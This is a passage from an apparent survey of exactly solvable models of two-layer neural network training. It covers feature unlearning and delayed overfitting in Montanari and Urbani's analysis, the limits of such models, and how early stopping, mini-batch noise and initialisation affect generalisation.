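Here h(z) is the average product of the outputs of two hidden units whose inputs have correlation z, and φ̂(z) is the corresponding average for one hidden unit and the target function φ. If φ has the same form as the hidden units, then φ̂ = h and the equations lead to a = v = 1. Every unit then points along the hidden direction, and the only remaining error comes from label noise.

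One example uses h(z) = φ̂(z) = 0.9z + z³/6 and τ = 0.3. The test error, including label noise, falls to τ²/2 = 0.045 by the end of the first stage, compared with 0.128 for the best linear function of the inputs.

In the third stage the network loses part of what it learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. A scaling argument shows which part. The linear part of the target contributes to the output in proportion to av, and the cubic part in proportion to av³. When a grows to order √M and v shrinks to order 1/√M, av stays of order 1, but av³ falls to order 1/M. The network therefore keeps the linear part and loses the rest, while its many large weights fit the noise. In the example, the formula for a network at the threshold of a perfect fit gives a final test error between 0.128 and 0.150, about three times the error after the first stage.

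Throughout the third stage, a changes much more slowly than the other variables, which settle almost as if a were fixed. Plotting the errors against a/√M therefore gives nearly the same curves as training with a fixed second layer. Whether the match becomes exact at infinite width is an open question.

### What is proved and what is computed

Montanari and Urbani prove two results for the actual network, without the Gaussian approximation. The first is that the second-layer weights grow at most at a constant rate. If the hidden units are bounded, the gap between test and training error is therefore at most of order (1 + t)²/√M, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of order M^(1/4). The second is that a and v follow the first-stage equations up to a time that grows as (ln M)^(1/3).

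These guarantees cover a much shorter time than the DMFT calculation. At M = 10,000, ignoring constants, the first guarantee rules out overfitting until about t = 10, whereas the DMFT calculation puts its onset at about t = 10,000. The three stages, the loss of features and the final errors come from numerical solutions of the approximate equations and from expansions for large M. The numerical solutions do not determine exactly how long the third stage lasts. The analysis also focuses on a single hidden direction whose linear part is not zero. It would have to be extended to handle several directions, where some features may take a time of order ln d to emerge.

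They conclude that larger networks start to overfit later. This holds when r is fixed, so a network with ten times as many units is also trained on ten times as many examples. The result doesn't show that widening a network delays overfitting on a given dataset.

### Do these models tell us about deep learning?

Critics usually object that solvable models lack depth, learned representations and realistic data, and the field's own papers acknowledge much of this. Huang and Deng note that an influential argument about the loss surfaces of deep networks rests on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical architectures, and they call finite width and finite data the main frontier. Zhou and colleagues leave deeper networks and trainable second layers to future work. Mori and Weber use Gaussian inputs without localised objects, although locating objects is much of what convolutional networks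 do.

In *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, Cui (2024) argues for models that are simple enough to solve exactly but keep the important aspects of a practical task. Cui cites an early success of this approach, in which exact calculations revealed sudden jumps to perfect generalisation where worst-case bounds showed only smooth improvement.

The three objections are not equally strong. The one about representations applies to linear classifiers but not to the networks in this section, whose hidden units find the relevant directions and can lose them again. The objection about real data partly holds. Goldt and colleagues' results also held on digit images, but a teacher network still produced the labels, and Gaussian models fail when the informative directions are not Gaussian. The objection about depth still holds, because the exact methods now cover some autoencoders and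 attention layers but with only a few hidden units, and none of the results above describes how the layers of a deep network learn together.

The models are good at separating causes. Goldt and colleagues changed only which layers learned, and Mori and Weber changed only whether positions shared weights. In a practical network, such a change would usually alter several other things too. A single solvable model can also refute a general claim. The student networks whose error rises with every extra unit are a clear counterexample to the suggestion, made by many researchers, that SGD by itself keeps large networks from generalising poorly.

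The models give testable predictions, such as the growth of second-layer weights to order √M before a network fits noise. So far, researchers have mostly tested these predictions on shallow networks and synthetic data. These tests show that the calculations are right, but showing that the same mechanism operates in a deep network would take more evidence.

### Which findings survive

Early stopping still helps in wide two-layer networks with noisy labels, but the timing can be less precise than for a linear classifier on two balanced clusters, which performs best after its first step from zero. In Montanari and Urbani's network, the test error stays near its lowest value from times of order 1 to times approaching M, so a rough stopping rule is enough. Stopping far too late does more harm than it does for the linear classifier, because the network fits noise and also loses the nonlinear part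 of what it learned. Deep networks do not always get worse with long training. The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on photographs kept improving on held-out images for thousands of passes.

Results on networks with hidden units give little support to the idea that mini-batch noise acts as a regulariser. In online training, the noise raises the final error, and extra hidden units can amplify this effect. Montanari and Urbani's network learns features and generalises well under gradient flow, which has no mini-batch noise. In phase retrieval, however, noise helps training succeed, and this benefit may carry over to other networks with non-convex losses.

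Initialisation matters more for networks with hidden units than for a linear classifier. If the second-layer weights in Montanari and Urbani's network start at order √M instead of order 1, the network quickly learns the best linear function and then fits noise without learning the nonlinear feature. In their example, its lowest test error is about 0.128, compared with 0.045 for small initial weights. However, if the large weights start below the threshold for a perfect fit, both networks end with similar weights and test errors. Similarly, for linear classifiers on two separable clusters, larger initial weights raise the lowest error during training but not the final one.

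The initial weights can also affect which solution a network reaches without affecting its error. In the quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues, rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so perfect solutions form a continuous family. With six student units and three teacher units, this family has 12 dimensions. At a small learning rate, training ends at the solution in this family closest to the initial weights, so two runs can end with very different weights and generalise equally well.
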